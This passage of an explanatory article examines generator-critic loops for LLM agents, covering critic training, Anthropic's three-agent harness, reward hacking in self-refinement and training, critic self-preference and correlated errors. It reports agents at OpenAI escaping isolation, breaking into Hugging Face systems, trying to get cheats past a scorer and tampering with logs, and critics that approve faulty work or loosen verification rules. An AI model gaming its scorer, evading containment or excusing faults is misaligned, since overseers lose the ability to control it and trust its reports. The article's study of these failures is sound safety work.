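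DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), a system for writing mathematical proofs, addressed the problem of critics inventing errors. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to list the errors in a proof and score it. A verifier rewarded only for the right score can correctly give a bad proof a low score but cite an error that doesn't exist. DeepSeek therefore used another model to check whether the listed errors were real and justified the score, and made the result part of the verifier's reward. The checking model can also be wrong, but confirming one stated error is usually easier than searching a whole proof for errors.

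A newer method, Caddie, rewards the critic for what the agent achieves after receiving its advice. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) stopped an agent partway through a task and had the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continued from the same point once with each. Advice that led to success earned the critic a higher reward than advice that led to failure. The agent didn't change, and nobody had to label individual steps as right or wrong.

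Both the critic and the agent in training were Qwen3-4B, a small model. On questions that require several facts from supplied passages, the trained critic raised the agent's success rate from 21.6 to 46.9 per cent. An untrained critic, given only instructions, raised it to just 23.3 per cent. On the household simulation ALFWorld, the trained critic raised success from 23.8 to 49.7 per cent, while the untrained one lowered it to 20.2 per cent.

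The trained critic also helped larger models that it had never worked with. Kimi K3's success on the passage questions rose from 38.6 to 51 per cent. When an untrained Kimi K3 acted as its own critic, success fell to 30.2 per cent. These runs allowed only 8,192 tokens of context, which may have hurt models that write at length, so the size of the fall might differ with a larger context. Even so, the fall is a good reason to test a capable model as a critic before assuming it will help.

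Trained critics were less reliable on new kinds of task. Polezhaev and colleagues tried two of them with two agents on two customer-service benchmarks and a web-research benchmark. Eleven of the 12 averages rose, some only slightly, but the critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success at web research from 48.8 to 44.5 per cent. The agents needed different advice on web research because the smaller one tended to stop searching too early, while the larger one often kept searching after it had enough evidence.

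Caddie suits tasks with many steps and tools. On a maths problem that a model can solve in one pass, the critic could earn its reward by solving the problem itself and telling the agent what to write. Training also requires restoring the environment to the same point for every piece of advice, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible on a live website.

### Anthropic's three-agent harness

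In March 2026, Anthropic published an account by its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran of a harness that builds whole applications. Rajasekaran had noticed that Claude tended to praise its own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate critic was also lenient at first, but making it sceptical proved much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

The method began with web design. Rajasekaran gave both agents four criteria: coherence, originality, competent handling of details such as spacing and contrast, and usability. Coherence and originality counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two. The critic learned the standard from examples with detailed scores. It explored each page in a browser, took screenshots and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started again in a different style.

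Each design went through 5 to 15 iterations, and a full run could take four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version to the last. On the tenth iteration of a site for a Dutch art museum, the generator replaced a conventional page with a three-dimensional room that visitors could walk through. Even before the critic had commented, first drafts made with the rubric were better than those made without it, and the phrase "museum quality" in the rubric pushed designs towards one particular look.

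For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The specification stayed high-level because a wrong technical detail could spread into everything built from it. The generator worked on one feature at a time, first proposing what it would build and how to test it. The critic reviewed each proposal until the two agreed. For a game maker's level editor, the definition of "done" had 27 criteria. After the generator built each feature, the critic tested the running application, and the feature failed if any score for depth, function, design or code quality fell below its minimum.

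In the main comparison in *Harness design for long-running application development*, a single agent and the harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5, received the same one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a more polished program with a playable game, though one level had a wall too high to jump over.

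The critic's bug reports were specific and useful. For example, it found that a tool meant to fill a rectangle placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag, and that the delete key didn't remove a selected character. The critic missed small layout problems, awkward controls and bugs in features that took several clicks to reach. In early runs, it had also found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, identified judgements to disagree with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable.

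Newer models made parts of the harness unnecessary. An earlier version repeatedly restarted the agent with a clean context, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too soon as its context filled up. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the generator could work for over two hours without dividing the job into features, and the critic could run only at the end of a build. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator attempted less without it. Removing one part at a time worked better than Rajasekaran's first attempt to simplify the harness, which removed too much at once and made it hard to tell which parts mattered.

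The simplified harness built a music production program in just under four hours for $124.70. The planner cost $0.46 and the critic's three rounds cost $10.39. The critic's comments led to two more rounds of building, which cost $42.77, so criticism and revision together made up about 43 per cent of the total cost. The critic found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. It couldn't judge the music, because Claude can't hear.

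### What one developer's account can show

Rajasekaran's account is good evidence that such a harness can work and that its critic can find real bugs. It also documents a habit of excusing faults, which the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But for the game maker it reports only one run of each system, and the person who built the harness judged the results. Trade coverage such as InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* summarises the claims without testing them.

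It is unclear from this account how much of the improvement came from the critic, because the harness also had a planner, a specification with 16 features and 22 times the budget. A fairer experiment would give a single agent the same $200 budget and the same browser for testing, repeat the comparison over many requests, and use judges who didn't know which system had built each result.

A hobby project called Harnessa tried to check some of the claims with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. A single agent passed three of five programming tasks, while a planner, generator and critic together passed four but took 1.8 times as long. Each system had only one counted run per task, so a difference of one task could easily be chance. The project also left out a run in which the three-agent system fixed the bug but failed because the harness couldn't read the critic's report.

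Its detailed results are more informative than its totals. On one task, the critic gave the program 8 out of 10 for function and passed it, although 11 of its 22 tests had failed. A harness that rejected any program with failed tests would have prevented that. The three-agent system passed one task that no other system passed, and it did so on its first attempt, before the generator had received any comments from the critic. Those comments therefore can't explain the success, but the planner's specification might.

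## How a generator can satisfy its critic without doing the task

Harnessa's critic once passed a program that had failed half of its tests. A weakness like that does more damage the longer a loop runs, because the generator keeps rewriting its work to raise the critic's score. If some feature of the text raises the score without helping the reader, later drafts can contain more and more of it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls.

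Suppose the airline's critic tends to give full marks for "next step" to any notice with the heading "What to do now". An early draft happens to use that heading and scores higher. The critic praises the clear structure, so the generator keeps the heading and replaces the clumsy instructions below it with "simply follow the easy steps to rebook by 6 pm". Without either agent intending it, the critic gives an even higher score to a draft that no longer tells passengers where to rebook.

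### How score and quality separate

A draft's score *S* is its quality *Q* plus the critic's error *E*:

*S* = *Q* + *E*

A harness that keeps the highest-scoring of several drafts favours both good drafts and drafts that the critic overrates. If draft quality and the critic's error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of ten drafts scores about 2.2 points above the average but is only about 1.1 points better. The rest of the gain in score comes from the critic's error.

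Random error therefore makes a loop look better than it is without making the work worse. A constant error does no harm at all. As Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, a critic that overrates every draft equally still ranks them correctly. Quality falls when the error favours something that damages the work, for example if the critic prefers long notices and passengers stop reading them. Between one round and the next, the clearest sign is

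*S*ₜ₊₁ > *S*ₜ while *Q*ₜ₊₁ < *Q*ₜ

where both are averages over many tasks.

More attempts also make a rare trick more likely to turn up. If one draft in a hundred contains a phrase that fools the critic, four drafts have a 4 per cent chance of including one, and a hundred drafts have a 63 per cent chance. Choosing among drafts can only return something the generator would have written anyway, but revision and training can make a rare phrase common.

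A loop can go wrong even when its critic makes no mistakes, if the critic measures only part of the task. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for agents that have to finish each task within a time limit. In one version of its example, the first agent can solve 20 tasks but is too slow on all of them, so it scores zero. The harness then accepts a series of updates that each raise the score, ending with an agent that scores 10 but can solve only those ten tasks. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often it does, and a user who needs quick answers might prefer the last agent. The paper suggests occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

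### When only the text changes

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that reward hacking doesn't require training. They took 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The critic, the generator and the human raters all had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style.

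Three people with a background in the humanities rated each version. No rater saw two versions from the same run, so they couldn't tell early drafts from late ones. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the critic and the human raters roughly agreed on the original essays. The critic's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the critic's stayed high. Grammar was the only part of the rubric on which both scores kept rising.

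The critic's scores depended heavily on how much conversation the two agents shared. Pan and colleagues showed each agent either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the critic's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one agent saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that a long history alone did not cause it. But the study used only 23 essays, so it could have missed a real gap. Giving the agents different amounts of history is therefore worth testing but is not a dependable fix.

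Pan and colleagues suspect that generator and critic are prone to the same shortcuts because they run on the same model, but one of their results counts against this. When a fresh copy of the model scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had contained something that fools GPT-3.5, it should have fooled the fresh copy too. The conversation itself seems more likely to have inflated the scores. A critic that can see its earlier advice, and a new draft written in response, may give a higher score for the attempt to follow that advice.

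A run printed in the paper fits this explanation. The critic's score for detail rose from 5 to 8 after a rewrite that mostly rephrased the student's sentences, and then to 9 after the generator changed the opening slightly and added two general sentences about leadership. In the next round the generator returned the essay unchanged, and the critic lowered the score to 7.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, reported a different kind of harm at about the same time. In the study, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, as judged by simulated readers rather than people, and the tweets also became more toxic. The score may have measured engagement well, but it left out toxicity, which a builder can address by adding a criterion. That wouldn't help with the essays, because the rubric already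 covered the qualities that the critic overrated.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the essays. Its scores were still too high, but the human ratings also rose in the later rounds. Both models are long out of date, and the closest evidence from 2026 concerns a slightly different loop, in which one model rewrites another agent's standing instructions to raise a judge's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such a loop for an agent that finds and explains defects. The judge gave high marks to explanations that used certain technical terms, so the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. According to Wahi, who reports the same case, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80 per cent, but the share of reported defects that were real did not rise.

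A trick like this affects more work than a bad essay does, because the agent uses the same instructions on every later task. It is also easier to find and undo, because anyone who compares the old and new instructions can see the added passage and restore the old version. Reading the change helps less when its effect is hard to predict, and Wahi warns that one added line can alter an agent's behaviour considerably.

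Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version in Anthropic's design harness. This is a weaker hint that the problem persists, because it was the taste of one person who knew which version was which. We can't tell from either case how often current models inflate their scores. Measuring that would take something like the essay experiment with current models and blind raters.

### When the generator learns from the scores

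Training changes the generator, so it can learn to repeat a trick that earns high scores from the critic. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) followed this process from start to finish by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on grade-school maths problems. After each solution, an evaluator read the problem and the solution and answered one question, "Is the answer correct?" The generator's reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". The evaluator was the same model as the generator and changed along with it, and neither saw the correct answers.

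At first this worked well. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost exactly as it did when the researchers trained the model on the known answers. When they continued training far past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer again and again. The generator had learned to write text that the evaluator scored highly regardless of the problem.

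A panel of evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judgements of four different models, which made the reward smoother, but the generator eventually found patterns that most of them accepted. Giving the evaluator the right answers to some of the problems worked much better. When it had answers to 10 per cent of them, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1 per cent, accuracy declined only slightly.

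It may seem odd that one problem in a hundred is enough. The generator can't tell which problems the evaluator has the answer to, so it can't save its tricks for the others. The logarithm probably helps too, though Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this. Suppose a trick makes the evaluator 99 per cent sure of a wrong answer, but only one-in-a-million sure when it has the right answer in front of it. Suppose also that honest, correct work always makes it 90 per cent sure. With known answers for 1 per cent of problems, the average rewards are

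trick: 0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.000001 ≈ −0.15

honest work: ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11

so honest work earns more. If the reward were the probability itself, the trick would win by 0.98 to 0.90. A builder who copies the 1 per cent figure with a different reward may therefore get a different result.

Checking against known answers doesn't help if the generator can see them. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the generator the right answer during training and a random one during testing. A generator rewarded only for matching the known answer mostly argued for whatever number it was given. When the evaluator instead judged whether the reasoning led from the question to the answer, over 80 per cent of the test solutions were right despite the false hint. Checking both the outcome and the reasoning can catch problems that either check alone would miss.

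*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, traces the general pattern to earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that true quality rises and then falls as a model is trained harder to maximize a learned score. Wahi adds that, depending on where the critic's errors lie, quality can instead improve throughout or fall from the start.

*Echo-N1* (2025) gives more direct evidence on whether such failures come from the interaction. Its developers built a critic to judge whether a chatbot's replies sounded human. The critic was right on about 91 per cent of ordinary test examples and did equally well on examples designed to catch superficial judgements. When they trained a chatbot on the critic's scores, it produced natural-sounding replies with no regard for logical consistency. The critic did well when tested on its own but failed once a generator was optimising against it, which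 comes close to meeting the definition of an emergent risk. The test arguably should have included fluent replies that make no sense, but it is hard to know which examples to include before a generator has found them.

### A critic that must prove its complaints

One remedy is to keep training the critic as the generator improves, and to check the critic's claims with something independent of both. In *RLAC* (2025), the generator writes a text or a program, and the critic names one specific thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date or an input that would crash the program. A validator then checks that one claim. If the fault is real, the critic is rewarded, and otherwise the generator is.

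The idea is that an output *a* is correct only if it passes every possible check *c*:

min over *c* of *R*(*a*, *c*) = 1

where *R* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Nobody can run every possible test on a program, so the critic learns to find the check that is most likely to fail. A generator that can withstand a perfect critic of this kind would have no faults left. Real critics miss things, so the guarantee holds only in theory.

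In the main test, small models wrote short biographies, and a program called FactScore served as the validator by comparing their claims with Wikipedia. The table shows averages per biography for Qwen3-4B after training under different conditions.

| Condition | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic and generator both learn | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
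| Only the generator learns | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Validator answers at random | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The generator trained with a fixed critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts than the one trained with a critic that kept learning, partly because it wrote less. It wrote fewer correct facts than the untrained model. It also learned to avoid the kinds of mistake that the fixed critic looked for. By the end, about 81 per cent of the facts that the fixed critic flagged as suspicious were true, compared with about 60 per cent for the critic that kept learning.

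On programming tasks, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds. Better code could explain some of that decline, but the critic that kept learning stayed above 39 per cent even though its generator ended up better than the fixed critic's, so the fixed critic must also have become easier to evade.

On longer biographies with Qwen3-8B, the method reached 88.9 per cent correct facts after 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every claim reached 86.7 per cent after 439,000. The gains in programming were smaller. Across several benchmarks, one model's average rose from 50.8 to 53.2, and a stronger model's from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on the results of ordinary software tests had already raised them to 52.3 and 55.9.

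FactScore both supplied the rewards and measured the outcome for the biographies, so a generator could have scored well by learning to exploit it. Nobody in the study rated whether the biographies were pleasant to read or left out something important. The programming benchmarks used separate tests, which makes the modest gains there more convincing.

The training depends on an accurate validator. When the verdicts were random, the biographies ended up slightly worse than with no training at all. The airline could use a validator to check whether a notice promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow, but no program can settle whether the tone is right. The study also covered only two kinds of task and models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a related system that retrains its judge on the agent's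 latest attempts, but the survey still lists keeping a judge reliable while an agent keeps optimising against it as an unsolved problem.

Developers who don't train models can still use part of this idea by requiring the critic to attach a test to each complaint and having the harness run the test before the generator sees the complaint. This should reduce false alarms, but it won't catch faults the critic fails to report.

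### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious known case of agents working against their own scoring system happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used a shared store of software packages to exchange messages and found a way online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

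In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at how the agents had worked together. Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The agents shared tools and findings and divided large problems into smaller jobs. One agent became a kind of planner and posted about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often delegated parts of them to others.

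Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible, and some of the tasks were. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

Early accounts gave a simpler explanation, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. OpenAI's report also describes agents looking there for solutions. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt's timeline supports METR's view, since agents that already had a general cheat needed a way to get it accepted more than they needed answers. With hundreds of agents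 involved, both aims were probably present.

METR based its conclusion on six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI, focusing on a single week and working under terms OpenAI set, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models involved. One investigator, Hjalmar Wijk, described the AI analysis as very credulous about the agents' own reasoning, which is a particular problem for a finding about motives.

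The case differs from a designed generator and critic in several ways. ExploitGym's scorer was an automated grading system that didn't give the agents comments to help them revise their work. Nobody had assigned the agents to be planners or executors, and OpenAI had tried to prevent them from communicating at all. The agents also acted on the systems around them, whereas the essay writer could only change its essay. In both cases, though, a score stood in for the task, and the AI worked on the score instead of the task.

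Interaction between the agents only partly explains the intrusion. As early as May, an agent given an accidentally impossible task had tried on its own to get around its restrictions. Testing agents one at a time could therefore have revealed the tendency, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. But the message board let agents use what others had found in separate tests, and agents adopted one another's goals. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that when some agents objected to a task on ethical grounds, others carried on with it, so a test of one agent that refused would have given false reassurance about the group.

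The practical lesson for an ordinary system is to keep the scorer, its answers and its logs where the generator can't read or change them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a much milder case in which agents found the answer key. These runs scored 100 per cent on all six sets of tests, while honest runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent. It also makes sense to let an agent report that a task is impossible and to have someone check that claim, since an agent that can only pass or fail has more reason to look for a way to pass without doing the task.

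### Signs to watch for

The most reliable sign that a generator is satisfying its critic without doing the task is that the critic's scores rise while blind human ratings or external checks stay flat. A builder can test for this by mixing first and final drafts from a few dozen tasks and asking people to rate them without saying which is which. As in the essay experiment, no rater should see two versions of the same piece. For code, hidden tests can replace the raters at almost no cost.

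Between human checks, a fresh copy of the critic can score the final draft without seeing the earlier conversation. If the critic in the loop gives the draft a much higher score, this suggests that the conversation history is inflating its scores. Similar scores are less informative, because some tricks fool the model with or without the history.

Loops that choose among many candidates, such as alternative prompts, also need some tasks that aren't used to make the choice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that such loops consistently overestimated their progress. It recommends scoring the first and latest versions on a separate set of tasks. With 64 tasks, this took 128 evaluations after 19 generations, a tenth of what the loop itself had used. A set that small can expose a large false gain but not a subtle one, because the margin of error is about 12 percentage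 points either way if an agent passes half of the tasks.

The critic also needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to adjust it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels on 80 per cent of 15 examples, but it agreed on only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. If the 15 were among the 54, it agreed on only about 41 per cent of the other examples.

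Some signs are visible in the work itself:

- the same reassuring phrases or technical terms appear in more and more drafts;
- the share of correct statements rises because the drafts say less;
- scores jump to 100 per cent on tasks that used to be hard;
- the critic's complaints turn out to be wrong more often, although independent tests still find faults.

Each of these can have an innocent cause. A set phrase may be good house style, and a better model may really solve every task. Reading a few of the highest-scoring drafts in full can help tell whether the cause is innocent, because the critic's errors are likely to be largest in those drafts.

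## How critics come to share or excuse the generator's errors

A critic can also approve bad work that wasn't tailored to win its approval. Suppose a notice promises every passenger a hotel room, but the airline pays only for passengers who have to wait overnight. The critic could approve the notice for at least four reasons, and a builder can test for each separately.

| Why the critic approves the notice | How to test for this cause |
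|---|---|
| It has the same gap in its knowledge as the generator, such as an outdated version of the policy | Give it the current policy |
| It favours text like its own | Swap in an equally wrong notice by an unrelated model |
| It gives way to a confident reply from the generator, or to other critics | Hide the reply and the other verdicts |
| It has learned from past feedback that approving pays better than checking | Clear its memory of earlier notices |

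Whatever causes a critic to pass more errors, the effect on accuracy is the same. When the airline's critic passed 30 per cent of wrong notices, 81.8 per cent of the notices it passed were right. If it passes 70 per cent of wrong notices, then out of 100 notices it lets through 54 right ones and 28 wrong ones, so 65.9 per cent of those it passes are right. Without any critic, 60 per cent would be right.

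### Shared gaps in knowledge

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. In the first, each question had three wrong options, and two models that were both wrong picked the same one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. In the second, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

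Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. Good models may also share some "errors" because their answer is right and the answer key is wrong. But a critic that chooses the same plausible wrong option as the generator will still approve it.

Suppose a critic solves each problem itself and passes any answer that matches its own. If it also gets half of the problems that the generator got wrong, wrong itself, the result depends on how often their answers match. If they match on 60 per cent of the problems both got wrong, the critic passes 30 per cent of the generator's wrong answers. If the critic gets 90 per cent of those problems wrong and the match rate stays the same, it passes 54 per cent.

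Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two good models often agree simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*k* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, *k* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

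Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers by 39 models to hard exam questions, with no answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After controlling for accuracy, they found that the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct but only 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. They acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

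Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different developers. If this is still true of current models, upgrading both the generator and the critic will reduce the number of mistakes the generator makes, but the critic may miss a larger share of them.

### Preference for familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. It is hard to measure because a good model's own answer may deserve the higher rating. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent judgements of their quality.

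Even when a model prefers its own wrong answers, it may not be favouring itself. A model usually gets a question wrong because the question is hard for it, so it is also likely to misjudge other answers to that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They measured how often a judge preferred its own inferior answer to a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer and repeated the comparison.

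On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer about a third of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often, which looks like confusion. On a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answer 43.5 per cent of the time, about 23 percentage points more often than it chose other models' worse answers. That seems to be a real preference for its own answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

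A precise rubric doesn't remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that software can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a particular test. Judges could be more than 50 per cent more likely to pass their own failed output than an unrelated model's. With a 50 per cent increase, a critic that passes 30 per cent of other models' wrong notices would pass 45 per cent of its own, and only 75 per cent of the notices it passed would be right.

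The results varied widely between models. On the programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark its own failures as passes as it was to do so for unrelated models. But 97 per cent of its verdicts were right, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and it may have misread the few tests its own programs failed in the same way when writing the programs and when judging them. On medical conversations, Llama 4 Maverick judged its own work more harshly than other models' work.

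The preference can extend to text from other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of older open-weight models, with no judge scoring its own text. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

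Familiarity may explain much of this effect. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. Answer order was a more serious problem. The judge picked a different winner in 55.4 per cent of cases when the researchers swapped the two answers. Builders whose critics compare drafts in pairs should run each comparison in both orders.

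### Does a critic from another developer help?

Using a critic from a different model family usually helps, though how similar the models are matters more than who made them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 12 models on each other's answers, including 108 pairs from different families. Models accepted wrong answers too readily when the answers were their own or came from a closely related model. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a checker of another family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias when models checked answers to questions about medical images, even though the checkers didn't know where each answer came from.

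*PROVE* (2026), a system for detecting false answers about medical images, scored 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when a different model checked them. The score is the chance that the checker ranks a false answer as more suspicious than a true one, so guessing would give 0.5. But the different model was always GPT-5.4, which was also the best checker. It scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored between 0.642 and 0.648 on theirs. Much of the gain therefore probably came from using a better critic, although every model did worst on its own answers.

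The figures from Kim and colleagues also suggest that choosing models from different companies has a limited effect on shared errors. Two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the collection of 71 models, and 6.6 points more often in the larger one. Accuracy had a much larger effect in the smaller collection, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. A model from a different company can even be a near-copy. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

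A panel of critics helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three critics each pass 30 per cent of wrong notices, independently, a majority vote passes 21.6 per cent. If all three pass the same wrong notices, the vote still passes 30 per cent. And if each critic independently passes 70 per cent, a majority vote passes even more, 78.4 per cent. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

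It makes sense to choose a critic by testing several candidates on the generator's own drafts and comparing their verdicts with correct ones from people or software. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* warns that a critic's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help. For example, if 60 of 100 notices are right, two critics could each judge 82 of the 100 correctly but make different mistakes. The first passes 54 right notices and 12 wrong ones, so 81.8 per cent of the notices it passes are right. The second passes 44 right notices and two wrong ones, which raises that share to 95.7 per cent, but it rejects 16 right notices instead of six.

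### Giving way to argument or to a majority

A critic may notice a mistake and then drop the complaint. The critic in Anthropic's harness did this in early runs without being challenged. A confident reply from the generator, or approval from other critics, can make this more likely.

In one group of simulations by Huang and colleagues, agents shared their opinions over several rounds before a moderator decided. The majority tended to prevail over agents with more expertise, even when the moderator initially disagreed with the majority. The team that deferred to a senior clinician made a similar mistake, but it followed one agent's status rather than the majority.

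Agreement is often good evidence, so a critic that ignored every other opinion would make mistakes too. The danger is treating opinions as separate evidence when they aren't independent. Ma and colleagues list this risk as false corroboration, where several agents seem to confirm a claim that they all took from the same source. If three critics approve the hotel promise after reading the same outdated policy page, the airline still has only one piece of evidence.

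The harness can reduce this risk by collecting each critic's verdict before showing it the others'. Some complaints are wrong, so a critic should still be able to withdraw one, but only for a reason that someone can check. For example, it could cite a policy clause that grants passengers a room, but not just claim that passengers expect one.

### Ten episodes of mutual checking

A critic that learns to approve work without checking it may behave perfectly at first. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, a paper unrelated to the medical system of the same name, studied this in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had devised earlier that year. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode:

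1. Each agent does its own task with tools, such as deciding whether some code has a bug.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, each of up to 200 characters.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Both agents find out whether the verdicts were right, and each writes a private note that it keeps for later episodes.

The rule was to accept work only on the basis of the other agent's complete log of tool calls. These logs typically ran to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but five messages hold only about 1,000, so the complete log could never fit and the rule always required rejection.

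The feedback penalized that verdict. A verdict earned 10 points if it matched whether the work was correct, and about 87 per cent of the work was correct. An agent that always accepted the work could therefore expect 8.7 points per verdict, while an agent that followed the rule could expect 1.3 and would repeatedly read that its verdict was wrong.

With Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but every agent had done so at least once by the sixth. Over all ten episodes, both agents did so in 65.0 per cent of cases. Luo and colleagues also analysed the original study's runs of ten models on the same tasks, where the figure ranged from 14 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model at the tasks, reached 82 per cent.

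This checking didn't separate good work from bad. Luo and colleagues' totals imply that the Qwen agents accepted about 71 per cent of the correct work and 81 per cent of the faulty work. The higher rate for faulty work could be chance, since there were only 26 faulty pieces.

The private notes help explain the change. In 78 per cent of cases where an agent learned that a rejection had been wrong, it wrote a note that loosened the rule, for example by deciding that a missing log shouldn't always mean rejection. After such a note, the agent accepted without the log in the next episode 72 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the note didn't change the rule.

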